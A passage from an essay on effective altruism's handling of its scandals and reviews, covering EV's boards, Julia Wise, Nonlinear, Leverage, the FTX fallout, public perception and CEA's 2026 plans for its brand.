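A review can help someone regain their place in a community by stating what they did wrong and what they must do about it. Julia Wise is the best-documented example. EV's boards considered firing or suspending members of her team, but decided to make the team write the rules it had lacked. Wise apologised publicly and kept her job. She could answer the review's specific criticism in a way she couldn't have answered continued complaints that the team protected its friends. This doesn't mean that the women who were harmed trust her again.

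The boards also gave Cotton-Barratt a route back by limiting his ban to two years and requiring training before he returned. Pace's post gave Nonlinear's founders no such route. He recommended that professional communities exclude them, but he couldn't set a term or conditions, and nobody else had the authority to decide when they had done enough to return. Event organisers had already been turning them away because of rumours. Informal exclusion like this can be right when the danger is serious, but it gives the accused little reason to admit anything, since an admission wouldn't shorten it.

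Kagan, by contrast, left EV's American board in 2023 over its conduct before and after the collapse. She supported its later decisions to repay the FTX estate and break up the organisation, but she doubted that the movement was on track to learn the relevant lessons. She worried about how much harm it might do in future because of the mistakes it had not addressed. She left the board but not the movement, and still offered to discuss her reasons with individuals. Her departure shows how not reviewing a failure can drive out the people most concerned about it, leaving a board that is more comfortable without a review.

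Holding a review can have a similar effect. CFAR held an event for current and former staff, which Anna Salamon found healing. It seems to have brought some of them closer, but also to have shown CFAR's former head of workshops, who declined his invitation, how distant he was from them. His account was probably among the most important.

### What outsiders see

Most outsiders will never read a review of EA. When Rethink Priorities surveyed the American public in early 2023, only about 1% of those who had heard of the movement mentioned FTX. Of 233 university students who had come across EA, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. CEA cites research from early 2025 in which people familiar with EA viewed it mostly favourably, much as they had the year before. So a published review mainly matters to a few people with particular reasons to care, such as donors, journalists, regulators and prospective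 staff.

Some of these people will take a frank review as a sign of honesty and others as a confession. The Charity Commission, the one regulator involved, gave some support to the first view. CEA's staff had feared that it would seize on any self-criticism, but EV's British charity reported itself within days of the bankruptcy, and the Commission later called its trustees diligent and quick. A private report to a regulator is different from a public one, though, and a bankruptcy estate looking for money would have been much less forgiving.

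Laurenson published a long account of Leverage with the cooperation of its founder, and it drew hostile responses. Morris called it propaganda, then used its contents to argue that Curzi had been right about the trauma. Today in Tabs concentrated on Laurenson's affection for the founder. Neither writer gave much credit for candour, but readers could check the text they were criticising. There was no such text about FTX, so *Time*, Semafor and the *New Yorker* relied heavily on unnamed sources, and *Time* reported that MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky had not answered its detailed questions. The comparison is rough, because FTX was a far larger scandal with a criminal trial, and a full report might have attracted equally bad coverage.

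By early 2026 CEA had come to treat outside opinion mainly as a question of brand, and said better communication and renewed growth would improve it. The number of people engaging with its programmes had grown by 20–25% in 2025 after two years of moderate decline, and it reported much higher morale, on evidence it called anecdotal. A former CEA employee who had also managed EA grants objected that FTX had damaged trust, and that the movement partly deserved this because its leaders had celebrated Bankman-Fried. If so, better communication would not address the cause, and the movement would do more good by improving its governance and transparency.

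The objection is persuasive about members, who had relied on those leaders' judgement, but less so about outsiders, most of whom had never trusted EA. CEA was also preparing for *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX that it expected in 2026, but did not know what tone it would take.
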